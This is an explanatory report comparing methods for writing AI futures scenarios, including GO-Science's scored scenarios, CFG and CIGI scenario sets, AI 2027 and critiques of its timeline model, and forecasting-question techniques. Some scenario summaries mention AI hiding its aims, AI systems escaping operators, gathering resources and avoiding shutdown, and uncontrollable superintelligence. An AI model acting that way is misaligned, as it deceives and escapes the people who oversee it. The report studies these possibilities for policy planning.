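GO-Science kept the same general method for the update. It reviewed the five uncertainties, found that they still covered the main questions, and made small changes after comments from reviewers. The largest change was to separate AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use AI, which gave six uncertainties. The team also rewrote the evidence behind them and defined a five-point scale for each. The ends of each scale are the limits of what seems plausible for 2030, so even a score of 1 for capability means AI much more capable than in 2026.

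| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected. Progress also slows in Open Frontier, but freely available models nearly catch up with the best private ones, which helps both businesses and criminals. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most remote jobs. People stay involved in Augmented Growth, and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, AI replaces many of them and the profits mostly go abroad. In Take-Off, the leading system hides its aims.

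Six factors with five values each allow 15,625 combinations, but four of GO-Science's five scenarios are revisions of earlier ones, so the choices made in 2023 still shape the set. GO-Science added the fifth, Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

The revisions suggest that GO-Science sometimes fitted the scores to the stories. It raised the use score of Transformation Economy's predecessor from 3 to 5 because many firms would have to adopt AI for it to disrupt the workforce as the story described. It cut the safety score of Take-Off's predecessor from 4 to 1 to better reflect the story's themes. The scores are also rough, since Slow Burn gets a 3 for access in its own chapter and a 2 in an annex.

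All three scenarios with a capability score of 3 or more have an adoption score of 4 or 5. GO-Science acknowledges that it generally assumed better AI would be used more, and that laws, habits or limited access could prevent this. It reports that only about one in four British firms used AI in 2026, and that fewer than a third of employees in those firms used it. Very capable AI that spreads slowly is therefore quite easy to imagine, but none of the scenarios covers it, so a department that wants to plan for it will have to write its own.

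### Fewer axes, or more

The best-known way to build a set is to choose two critical uncertainties, make them the axes of a grid, and write a story for each quarter. Four stories are easy to remember, and everyone can see how they differ. But five uncertainties give ten possible grids, so the stories depend mostly on which two the planners choose. If those two are closely related, one or two of the stories will be hard to believe.

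If GO-Science had used only capability and access as its axes in 2023, "AI Disrupts the Workforce" and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" would have fallen in the same quadrant, since both have powerful AI under tight control. But the first is about specialised tools that replace workers, and the second a system so general that nobody can test it fully. They call for different policies, and a planner with a two-axis grid would probably have written only one of them. Pierre Wack's first attempt at Shell, which was unhelpful, was a grid of this kind.

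The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, used three factors for a workshop in March 2025. It ran the event with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, for about 30 security officials, researchers and people from the AI industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, distinguish five rates of progress, two levels of human control over AI, and three arrangements of leading developers (many, two, or one far ahead). That gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, from which they selected five:

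- AI Stall, in which AI barely improves by 2030 but is easier to control
- Precarious Precipice, in which advanced AI mostly obeys its users but society as a whole becomes fragile
- Hypercompetition, in which two or more rivals have controllable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at most or all mental tasks
- Hyperpower, in which a single actor has it
- Rogue ASI, in which nobody can control it

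They preferred extreme futures because these are harder to deal with and governments tend to neglect them. They skipped AGI as a separate stage because they expected it to lead to superintelligence almost at once. They included two scenarios in which humans control a superintelligence, because some companies and policy makers are counting on this, but they thought such control was very unlikely if superintelligence came soon.

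These reasons suit a security workshop, but following them leaves out some worrying futures in the middle. Cass-Beggs and da Mota considered only controllable versions of weaker AI, because control seems more feasible there and people would use such systems more. In GO-Science's Open Frontier scenario, which falls in the part of the table they left empty, progress has slowed, but some AI systems have escaped their operators, gathered resources and avoided being shut down.

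The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, began with 25 factors and kept nine that mattered for decisions and were as causally independent of each other as possible. It turned each into a yes-or-no question with a fairly exact definition, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. Nine questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. The team ruled out some pairs and triplets of answers, grouped the remaining combinations into about ten typical futures, and described each future year by year.

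Checking pairs of answers for contradictions isn't always enough, because some pairs are contradictory only when combined with a particular third answer. CFG asked whether one developer was at least a year ahead of all its competitors, and whether the leading American developer was less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Both answers can't be yes if the front-runner is an American company, but they can if it is an international consortium. CFG therefore ruled out two yeses only where there was no international agreement on AI safety, which removed 2⁶ = 64 combinations. As the questions are worded, however, this rule also excludes a possible future in which there is no agreement and a Chinese company is a year ahead of everyone, since the American lead over China would then be less than a year.

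CFG also removed combinations that it considered plausible but less useful. It left out futures in which powerful models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It explained that these were not unlikely, but that policy makers had more to learn from cases of misuse. This serves the same purpose as GO-Science's vote, but readers can see the reason for the choice. However, someone who reads only the finished stories may wrongly conclude that open models always lead to disaster.

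After working out the combinations, CFG asked 20 experts to comment on drafts of the scenarios. The team had assumed that an arms race between the United States and China would end in open conflict. Some experts thought that a long, tense stand-off was also possible, so the finished version includes both endings.

### Who picks the axes

Scenario builders have to decide which questions matter before anyone can check or vote on the answers. CFG left job losses out of its nine questions because it considered them a consequence of other factors, mainly how well AI works without supervision. GO-Science gave job losses their own axis. Both choices are defensible, since CFG was writing about the governance of advanced AI, while GO-Science was writing for every department, including those that deal with employment.

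The choice of experts matters for the same reason. Of the 29 outside experts GO-Science names in its first report, six worked at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, and none represented a trade union. The 32 members of the public it consulted gave their views on the five scenarios but did not help choose the axes. CFG kept people with direct industry ties out of its group to stay independent of commercial interests, though this presumably meant the group knew less about what companies are planning.

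The scenario teams also know each other. Cass-Beggs and da Mota were both in CFG's expert group, and CFG took GO-Science's use of morphological analysis as support for its own. Similarities between their scenario sets are therefore only weak evidence that they have found the right axes.

A survey can help by showing which questions experts disagree about. Ojanen and colleagues ran a policy Delphi on European AI governance in 2024, and its results could be used this way, although it was not meant to produce scenarios. Of the 203 experts they invited, 22 answered the first questionnaire, 19 answered the second, and 12 answered both. In the first round, participants judged how likely and how desirable a series of statements about the future were. In the second, they mostly judged the importance of particular policies.

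In the first round, 81 percent thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. A scenario writer could treat this as background, as GO-Science did with the steady improvement of AI models. Whether the EU's AI Act would stay suitable as AI improved would make a better axis, because opinion on it was much more divided. About a third thought it likely, a quarter thought it unlikely and the rest chose the middle of the scale.

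Hopes also differed widely from expectations, with 86 percent of the panel calling strong global institutions for governing AI by 2030 desirable but only 28 percent calling them likely. In the second round, 84 percent said it was important to give regulators enough resources to enforce the AI Act, which ranked first among six ways of keeping the law up to date. Schemes that let companies try out products under a regulator's supervision ranked last.

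The definition of consensus and the make-up of the panel are both reasons to treat these results with caution. Ojanen and colleagues defined high consensus as at least 80 percent of answers falling on two neighbouring points of a five-point scale. By that rule, the panel reached high consensus that governments were "neutral to unlikely" to restrict large models severely for safety reasons, although half of the people who formed that consensus had chosen the middle of the scale. In the second round, 80 percent rejected continued reliance on self-regulation by industry, but only one of the 19 respondents came from industry. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that the panel's make-up may have increased its faith in regulation.

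The study also departed from the usual Delphi procedure by letting newcomers join in the second round and giving the panel only general findings from the first. This suited the search for disagreements, but it means the study can't show whether anyone would have changed their mind after seeing other people's reasons.

### Leaving out likelihoods and the government

None of the three scenario sets includes probabilities. GO-Science argues that scenarios are meant for deep uncertainty, where calculating odds doesn't help. CFG considered adding likelihoods but wanted readers to think about each future and the decisions leading to it, rather than about which was most probable. Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask readers to set likelihood aside temporarily, though they call some of their futures unlikely. They also rely on probability when they argue that even a 5 percent chance of AGI or superintelligence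 within five years would be too high for governments to ignore.

Whether scenarios should carry explicit probabilities is disputed, but the people who build them still have to judge likelihood. In 2023, GO-Science left a self-improving superintelligence out of its five main scenarios and listed it among its "wildcards", which it described as possible but not likely by 2030. By 2026, the main set included a similar scenario, Take-Off, in which AI improves itself rapidly and outperforms experts at almost every mental task from 2029. GO-Science had evidently changed its view of what was plausible, but neither report gives a probability, so readers can't tell by how much.

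The scenarios leave out action by the British government so that officials can use them to test their own proposals. Officials couldn't do this properly if the scenarios already contained a policy that dealt with the problem. GO-Science accepted that the omission made the scenarios less realistic, and wrote in the first report that it was implausible to imagine the government doing nothing before 2030.

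The rule is also hard to keep. The Augmented Growth scenario depends on shared international safety standards that the EU and the Five Eyes countries helped to set up. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so its government must have helped to create those standards. An official who wanted to test a proposal for British participation in such standards would first have to remove them from the scenario.

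## How is a single detailed scenario written, and what does it add?

GO-Science, CFG and the CIGI team each wrote several futures. The other main method is to write a single story with dates and numbers, in which governments and companies act as the writers think they would. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known example. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose AI takes over the company's programming in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by about the end of the year.

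### Writing forwards from the present

Daniel Kokotajlo had tried the method in *What 2026 looks like*, written in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote the most plausible 2023 that could follow, and continued this way to 2026. He worked forwards because, in his view, most authors choose an ending first and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events don't unfold towards a chosen ending. Writing forwards makes it harder to arrange events this way, but an author who expects disaster can still bias each step slightly towards it.

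Much of the 2021 story proved correct. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, reviewed it with Kokotajlo and credited him with foreseeing training runs that cost over $100 million, American limits on chip sales to China, and a shift from building bigger models to letting them work longer before answering. He dated the chip dispute about two years too late and wrongly expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024. One success is weak evidence for the method, though, because people tend to forget the stories that turn out wrong.

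Five people wrote AI 2027 using the same procedure with more resources. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then each following period until they reached an ending, and then scrapped the draft and started again. They extrapolated trends, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-play sessions in which people act out a crisis) and took comments from more than 100 readers. The scenario's numbers come partly from the trends. For example, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and in the story OpenBrain's late-2025 model takes 4 × 10²⁷, or 200 times as many.

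In the first ending, "race", AI kills everyone. The authors then wrote a "slowdown" branch from roughly the same premises because they wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. They therefore had an outcome in mind before they wrote the second ending, which is closer to the backwards writing that Kokotajlo had criticised. They still describe their goal for the whole scenario as predictive accuracy and say that neither ending is a recommendation.

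### Assuming a near future, or recommending one

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, proposed a related method called nearcasting. The analyst asks what people should do if transformative AI, meaning AI that dramatically speeds up science and technology, arrives in a world much like today's. The name comes from "nowcasting", such as estimating who would win an election if it were held today.

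Karnofsky imagined a company, Magma, that expects to be able to build transformative AI within about a year and could hold it back for 6 to 24 months to make it safer. He didn't expect events to go exactly this way. One obvious problem is that the rest of the world has changed little in the scenario, so such powerful AI would have to appear very suddenly. But the assumption makes the questions concrete, and if AI does come that soon, there will be little time to think once it arrives. Analysts can also repeat the exercise every few years to see whether their advice changes. Karnofsky starts with Magma already close to building transformative AI, whereas Kokotajlo's method would require an explanation of how it got there.

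The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is about as detailed as AI 2027, but it describes what the authors think governments should do, which is why its full title adds "Plan A". In the story, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo likewise called the plan a proposal, not a prediction, in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise.

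Unlike GO-Science's scenarios, AI 2040 is a policy, written in enough detail for people to criticise it. Whether a recommendation is followed doesn't show whether it was good, so the plan may still be good even if the two governments never reach a deal. It is more useful to ask whether the plan would work and whether anyone could get it adopted. One reader objected that the scenario needs American politicians to accept, by 2028, that AI policy is mostly about a race with China, and that it never considers a government takeover of the AI companies.

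### The probability of a whole story

A story is true only if everything in it happens. Suppose it has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening given that all the earlier ones have. The probability of the whole story is the product of the ten chances:

0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

If a scenario has ten steps and each is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the whole scenario has about an 11 percent chance of happening. With steps of 90 percent the chance is 35 percent, and it reaches 50 percent only if each step is about 93 percent likely. AI 2027 has far more than ten steps.

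The same arithmetic shows how a story can be false as a whole and still get most things right. If the steps were independent, there would be a 68 percent chance that at least eight of the ten happened. In practice, failures tend to come in groups because the steps depend on each other. For example, if AI can't take over programming at OpenBrain, most of what follows in 2027 can't happen either.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, gave a similar account of it in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He and his co-authors wrote what they thought most likely on the main points, such as how soon AI would take off, whether it would share human goals and how far governments would get involved. They then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. For example, they made themselves choose specific goals for the AI, although they thought these were very hard to predict. A decision maker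 should therefore give much more weight to the main points than to the details, but the finished text presents both in the same confident tone.

### Why the story is set in 2027

The most likely year for an event (the mode) can come well before the year by which it has a 50 percent chance of happening (the median). The table uses invented figures for the arrival of AGI.

| Year | Chance that it arrives that year | Chance that it has arrived by year's end |
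|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 14% | 40% |
| 2029 | 11% | 51% |
| Later or never | 49%, spread over many years | |

The forecast's mode is 2027 and its median is 2029. The median is often later than the mode in forecasts of new technology, because the technology can't arrive before the present but could take decades longer than expected.

The authors set their story in 2027 because that was the median AGI forecast of Kokotajlo, who led the project, when they began writing. By the time they published it, 2027 was still their most likely year for AGI, but Kokotajlo's median had moved later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the medians at publication as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland.

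Many readers missed this. The authors put it in a footnote, and Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the story in a livelier style, subtitled his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But the scenario's title includes a year, and Kokotajlo told a journalist that the team predicted AI agents "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so", according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Readers could understandably take that as a firm prediction.

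The confusion mattered when the forecasts changed, because The Guardian and other outlets compared the old mode with a new median in articles about the project's new model. This exaggerated how far the authors had moved. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had gone from 2028 to the end of 2030, and it later became earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave more than a 50 percent chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, the other researcher in that discussion, put the chance at around 20 percent.

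### How the story compares with events

AI 2027 gives dates and numbers, so people can check it as time passes. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated how fast each quantity was moving compared with the scenario. The table shows some of the results.

| Item | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
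| Leading AI company's yearly revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, the project put progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and judged that most of the non-numerical predictions were on schedule. Averaging all 15 numerical predictions would have given 75 percent, but seven of those were about computing power, so the project sensibly averaged by category instead, which made its forecasts look less accurate. At 65 percent, the rapid rise from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected it somewhat later, because they thought growth in computing power would slow.

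*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), published in April by someone with no connection to the project, graded 53 of the scenario's predictions: 14 confirmed, 3 ahead of schedule, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 "emerging" and 9 not yet testable. Its headline figure counts the first three groups as doing well, which gives 27 of 53, or 51 percent. Leaving out the emerging and untestable predictions raises this to 27 of 31, or 87 percent, while counting only confirmed ones lowers it to 26 percent. The tracker also reports that most predictions about AI's abilities are running late, though it labels only four of the 53 as behind. Some dangers came early. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown security flaws about a year before an AI does something similar in the scenario.

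By August, the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the story's speed. At 75 percent, something the story places two years after publication would take two years and eight months. But the authors had dropped some old predictions from the list, including the mid-2025 test scores, which may explain part of the improvement since February. They also recorded clear misses. In the story, China has merged its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026. The authors had not heard of such a merger and thought they would have if it had happened. The story also overestimated how well American companies would protect themselves against criminal hackers and disloyal staff.

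The authors did two of these three gradings themselves, and the tracker's author used the project's grades as a reference where possible. Still, the revenue figures and test scores leave little room for favouritism, and they fairly consistently indicate that events have broadly resembled the story but moved somewhat more slowly. The more dramatic steps, in which AI improves itself and people lose control of it, were still in the future when the authors last graded the story.

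### Criticisms of the timeline model

AI 2027 came with a separate model to forecast when a company would have a "superhuman coder", meaning AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One version extends a trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80 percent of the time, as measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025), a computational physicist writing under a pseudonym, criticised this model in detail but did not critique the story itself.

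The main target was a curve on which growth keeps speeding up. The task length starts at 15 minutes and first doubles after 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The total time for an endless number of doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

On this curve, AI can handle tasks of unlimited length in less than four years. The starting length doesn't appear in the formula, so the date would be the same even if AI could initially do only a nanosecond's work. titotal also drew two curves that fitted METR's data about equally well. One went to infinity by 2030, while the other reached only tasks that take a few months.

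The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) argues that anyone who lowers the starting length should also make the first doubling slower, because how hard it is to double depends on how capable the AI already is. It also argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no maximum task length, so growth must eventually become faster than steady doubling. This is a good argument that the curve bends upwards eventually, but it doesn't show that the bend has started or that 10 percent is the right figure. The response agrees that many different lines fit the past data.

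titotal then ran the model backwards. For earlier years it implied that AI had been slowing research down, although one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools made progress 3 to 30 percent faster. Here the authors admitted a mistake in the code. It took AI to be speeding up research 1.1 times at the start and 8.5 times at the end, and filled in the values between by multiplying by a constant factor. The halfway value was therefore √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1. They had meant to do this only for the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9. Correcting this alone delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months.

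Together, corrections and improvements from titotal, another critic and the team itself moved the median from this version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent. The authors call revisions of this size normal in a young field and, to their credit, had offered to pay people who found errors. But a decision maker who relied on the first version was using a date that was, by the authors' later estimate, more than two years too early.

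The second version of the model used RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. titotal complained that the write-up showed a curve fitted to the scores, while the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. The forecasters replied that they had drawn on the curve when choosing those dates and had explained in the write-up why they adjusted it, but they agreed to make this clearer.

The authors conceded more about a widely shared graph of the growth in task length, after titotal pointed out that the model had not produced it. They said they had meant it as a simplified illustration, and apologised for an error they later found in it. The error also affects the grading. In February, task lengths were growing at 66 percent of the pace on the published graph, but at 104 percent of the pace of a typical run of the model that fits the story.

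Others disagreed about how much this matters. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that contributed to the timeline forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

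The remaining disagreement is whether a weak model is better than none. titotal wants models to have strong theory or tested data behind them before anyone makes decisions with them, and recommends plans that would work however AI develops. The authors reply that people can't avoid guessing. Someone who starts law school is betting that lawyers will still have work in ten years, whether or not they put a number on it. That seems right, but it only justifies making an estimate. A rough one, stated plainly, would be enough without 300 lines of code, although the code did at least let a stranger find the mistakes.

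### What the detail adds, and how it can mislead

GO-Science rates its Take-Off scenario 1 out of 5 for security and 4 out of 5 for adoption. Those scores alone don't explain why people would rely on an unsafe system. Someone writing a story with dated events has to say who decides to use the system, what they know at the time and why nobody stops them. Kokotajlo told Collier that writing this way sometimes makes a future look more plausible than he expected, because each step makes sense, and sometimes reveals a plot hole he can't fix.

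Writing a story can also raise questions that nobody had thought to put on a list of factors. When Kokotajlo reached the mid-2020s in his 2021 story, he had to decide what chatbots would tell people who asked whether they had feelings. He guessed that companies would first train them to deny having feelings and that this answer wouldn't last, and he thinks he was partly right. Stories also help people clarify their disagreements. Two experts who disagree about whether AI will develop "fast" may mean different things by the word, and they will find out sooner if each has to write down what happens in a given month.

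But writing a story exposes only the gaps that the writer notices. Kokotajlo imagined AI assistants in 2026 that played video games with their users, which seemed an obvious product. He later realised that he had never worked out what it would cost for a model to process all that video, or how little extra money the feature would bring in.

The same 2021 story shows how detail can mislead. Its most vivid passages describe an internet split by AI propaganda into separate territories for the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia, with Mormons building a Christian network with its own email program and payment system. Each step extended a trend that was real in 2021. Kokotajlo now thinks he was probably wrong about most of this, though he says the effects of propaganda are hard to measure. Details like the email program make the story easier to picture, but adding them can only lower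 the probability that the whole story comes true.

AI 2027 carries the same risk on a larger scale. Almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks, and titotal suspected that it spread so widely because it combined a gripping story with research that looked rigorous. Experiments can test whether vivid stories change people's estimates. A forecast with that many readers might also influence the events it describes. AI 2027 could have reduced the danger of misreading by printing a probability next to each major step, so that readers could multiply the probabilities themselves.

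## How are scenarios tied to questions that can be checked?

GO-Science, CFG and the CIGI team left probabilities out of their scenarios, and some researchers think this is the right approach for AI. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI strategy, argues that AI forecasts are too unreliable to base policy choices on. Experts contradict each other, their answers change with the wording of the question, and there are no past cases of transformative AI from which to estimate a probability. The group therefore recommends testing each strategy against several scenarios.

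Ideally a strategy would work in every scenario. Convergence Analysis accepts that most will work in some and fail in others, and that somebody must then judge which scenarios are more likely. Forecasters raise the same point as an objection to scenario work. In 2020, RAND published four scenarios for China in 2050, in which the country dominates the world, leads in Asia and beyond, stagnates, or falls apart. A government can't do much with such different scenarios unless it has some idea which to expect. It could look for policies that suit all four, but hedging is expensive, and it makes less sense as one scenario becomes much more likely than the others.

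Probabilities also let people learn from their mistakes. If planners say only that a scenario is plausible, no later event can show that they were wrong. *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) contrasts the forecasters' view with that of scenario planners, who reply that there are too many possible futures for anyone to calculate their odds. In an interview, Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020), Peter Scoblic criticised some forecasters for believing that careful modelling could make the future known, and some scenario planners for talking as if nothing about it could be known.

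### Clusters of short-term questions

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) proposes a way to combine scenario planning with forecasting. Planners first write the scenarios, then write a cluster of short-term questions for each one. The answers would give early signs of whether the world is heading towards that scenario. Each question has to be precise enough that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means.

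The sample questions for the scenario in which China dominates included whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, and whether China's economy would grow by more than 10 percent in 2023. Another was when China's international television network would have a larger weekly audience in Africa than Voice of America. If the forecasts for a whole cluster of questions rise together, the government may want to rethink its strategy before the events happen. Even a rise from 10 to 20 percent in the chance that China takes the island is useful for the US Navy to know.

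American intelligence agencies have kept lists of warning signs, such as large troop manoeuvres, since the early 1960s. But an analyst who expects an attack can mistake an ordinary exercise for a sign of one. A precise question reduces this problem by defining "large" in advance.

The more an event's probability differs between scenarios, the more planners learn from whether it happens. Suppose an event has a 40 percent chance if China is on course to dominate and a 10 percent chance otherwise. If it happens, the odds of dominance rise fourfold, and if it doesn't, they fall by a third. Scoblic and Tetlock gave no such figures for their sample questions, and some of the answers would have been weak evidence. China's economy grew by about 5 percent in 2023, but hardly anyone had expected 10 percent, so the result ruled out very little.

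### Foretell

Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, describe a simplified version of this idea that they tested at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The pilot project, Foretell, began with three scenarios for 2025:

- Tense Economic-Security Balance, in which tension between the United States and China rises and the AI industry booms
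- Virtually Integrated, in which tension falls and the industry booms with the help of remote workers around the world
- Domestic & Securitized, in which tension rises and a shrinking industry depends more on defence money

They left out the fourth combination, falling tension and a declining industry, because they judged it unlikely after consulting experts.

The team broke each scenario down into predictors, such as rising tension, and then chose metrics for each predictor. It showed past values of each metric to a crowd of forecasters, mostly graduate students, and asked for future values. It then measured how far the crowd's forecast departed from a projection of the past trend:

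trend departure = gap between forecast and projection / size of the projection's 95 percent confidence interval

Dividing by the confidence interval allows for some metrics being more erratic than others. For trade between the United States and China in 2021, the crowd forecast $505 billion, $142 billion below the projection. The confidence interval was $156 billion, so the departure was 142/156, or about 0.9. The other three metrics for tension were visas for highly skilled Chinese workers (1.1), unfavourable American opinion of China (0.5) and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace (0). The average of all four was 0.6, so the crowd expected tension to rise faster than the trend.

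Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tension were the most likely. However, a simple average of their predictors for each scenario puts Virtually Integrated first at about 0.9, followed by Tense Economic-Security Balance at 0.3 and Domestic & Securitized at −0.9. Virtually Integrated ranks first because growing remote work was a sign of that scenario, and the crowd expected remote software jobs to exceed the trend by 5.2, far more than any other metric. The forecasts date from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, so this effect may be temporary. Page and colleagues had sensibly advised against averaging at this level until they had more metrics, but that left them without a rule for ranking the scenarios from the forecasts.

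A trend departure also isn't a probability. If tension had already been rising steeply for years, a forecast that it would keep rising at the same rate would score zero, even though the world would be moving toward one of the tense scenarios. The measure is better suited to the other use Page and colleagues had in mind, warning analysts when something is changing unexpectedly.

### Indicators from four worlds in 2030

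The forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop in 2023 to find policies that would reduce the risk from AI. They started with four possible worlds in 2030, which differed in how suddenly AI advanced and in whether companies and countries cooperated. Experts then suggested indicators, observable developments that would show which world was coming or help bring it about. The organisers ranked these, matched policies to the top twenty or so, and wrote forecasting questions.

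Some of these questions asked for conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another event happens or somebody takes an action. For example, participants estimated the chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030, with and without certain policies on AI hardware. Their estimates were 51 percent and 68 percent, and the lower one presumably assumes that governments adopt the policies. Such forecasts are more useful to an official than a probability for the whole scenario, because they estimate what a particular action would change. But only five or six people answered the average question, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat the figures as fully authoritative.

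The workshop's stories also contained details that people could check without a formal question. In one story, criminals use AI to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the scandal leads to an international pause on the largest training runs. China is at least five years behind the United States throughout the story. The best Chinese models are now only months behind the American ones, so at least that detail was wrong.

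### Forecasting a vote on the scenarios

A panel can also decide which scenario came true. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, has surveyed a panel of more than 300 AI experts since 2025. The institute described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked the experts what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match for reality. The average answers were 28 percent for slow and 23 percent for rapid, which leaves 49 percent for moderate.

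The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first reported these figures as each scenario's probability. Readers, including titotal, objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. A forecaster who is certain the panel will split 28, 49 and 23 thinks the rapid scenario has no chance of winning the vote. Another who expects a unanimous panel, with a 23 percent chance that it chooses the rapid scenario, would give the same answer. The institute corrected its wording and, in *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), also asked the panel when the rapid scenario would arrive.

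### How to build a conditional tree

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, developed at the same institute, for choosing the short-term questions. A conditional tree starts from an "ultimate question" about the distant future and branches at earlier events that would change the probability of the outcome. The team used it to ask whether AI would cause human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving, by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters.

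Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewee first estimated the probability of extinction, then suggested events that might happen by an early date, such as 2030, and would make them much more worried. Each event had to be at least 10 percent likely, though people still tended to suggest dramatic and improbable ones. The interviewee picked the best event and estimated the chance of extinction if it happened. They then supposed it had happened and repeated the exercise for a later date, usually three times in all. The team offered $1,000 to people whose interviews led to the most valuable questions.

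A separate group of writers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with resolution criteria. One suggestion concerned AI systems that shut people out of ordinary life. The finished question lists several ways this could happen by 2030, such as AI preventing at least 5 percent of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute answering each question. The team used these answers, along with the views of colleagues who knew the experts' thinking, to choose a shorter list of questions for careful forecasts, which took about 20 minutes each.

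### How far an answer moves belief

To score a question, the team needs a forecaster's probability for the ultimate question, for the indicator, and for the ultimate question if the indicator occurs. Suppose someone puts catastrophe at 10 percent and gives the indicator a 30 percent chance, and would put catastrophe at 20 percent if it occurred. These figures also fix the probability of catastrophe if it doesn't occur, which can be called x:

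0.10 = 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × x

x = (0.10 − 0.06) / 0.70 ≈ 0.057

So there is a 30 percent chance that the forecaster's estimate will rise by 10 points, to 20 percent, and a 70 percent chance that it will fall by about 4.3 points, to 5.7 percent. The average size of the movement is

0.30 × 10 + 0.70 × 4.3 ≈ 6 points

The rises and falls must cancel out on average, because a forecaster who expected to be more worried next year should already be more worried today. The same arithmetic shows when answers are inconsistent. If this forecaster said that the indicator would raise the probability of catastrophe to 40 percent, that branch alone would contribute 0.30 × 0.40, or 12 percent, which is more than their overall estimate of 10 percent. The survey prompted people to revise answers like this.

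An alarming event makes a poor question if it is very unlikely. Suppose an event would raise a forecaster's estimate from 10 to 60 percent but has only a 1 percent chance of happening. Averaged over both outcomes, the estimate would move by only 1 percentage point.

McCaslin and colleagues used a logarithmic measure instead of percentage points, because a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent doubles the risk and a rise from 15 to 15.1 percent hardly changes it. They calculated how much of a forecaster's uncertainty about the ultimate question the answer would remove on average, as a share of what a perfect oracle would remove. A probability p has an uncertainty, or entropy, of

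H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

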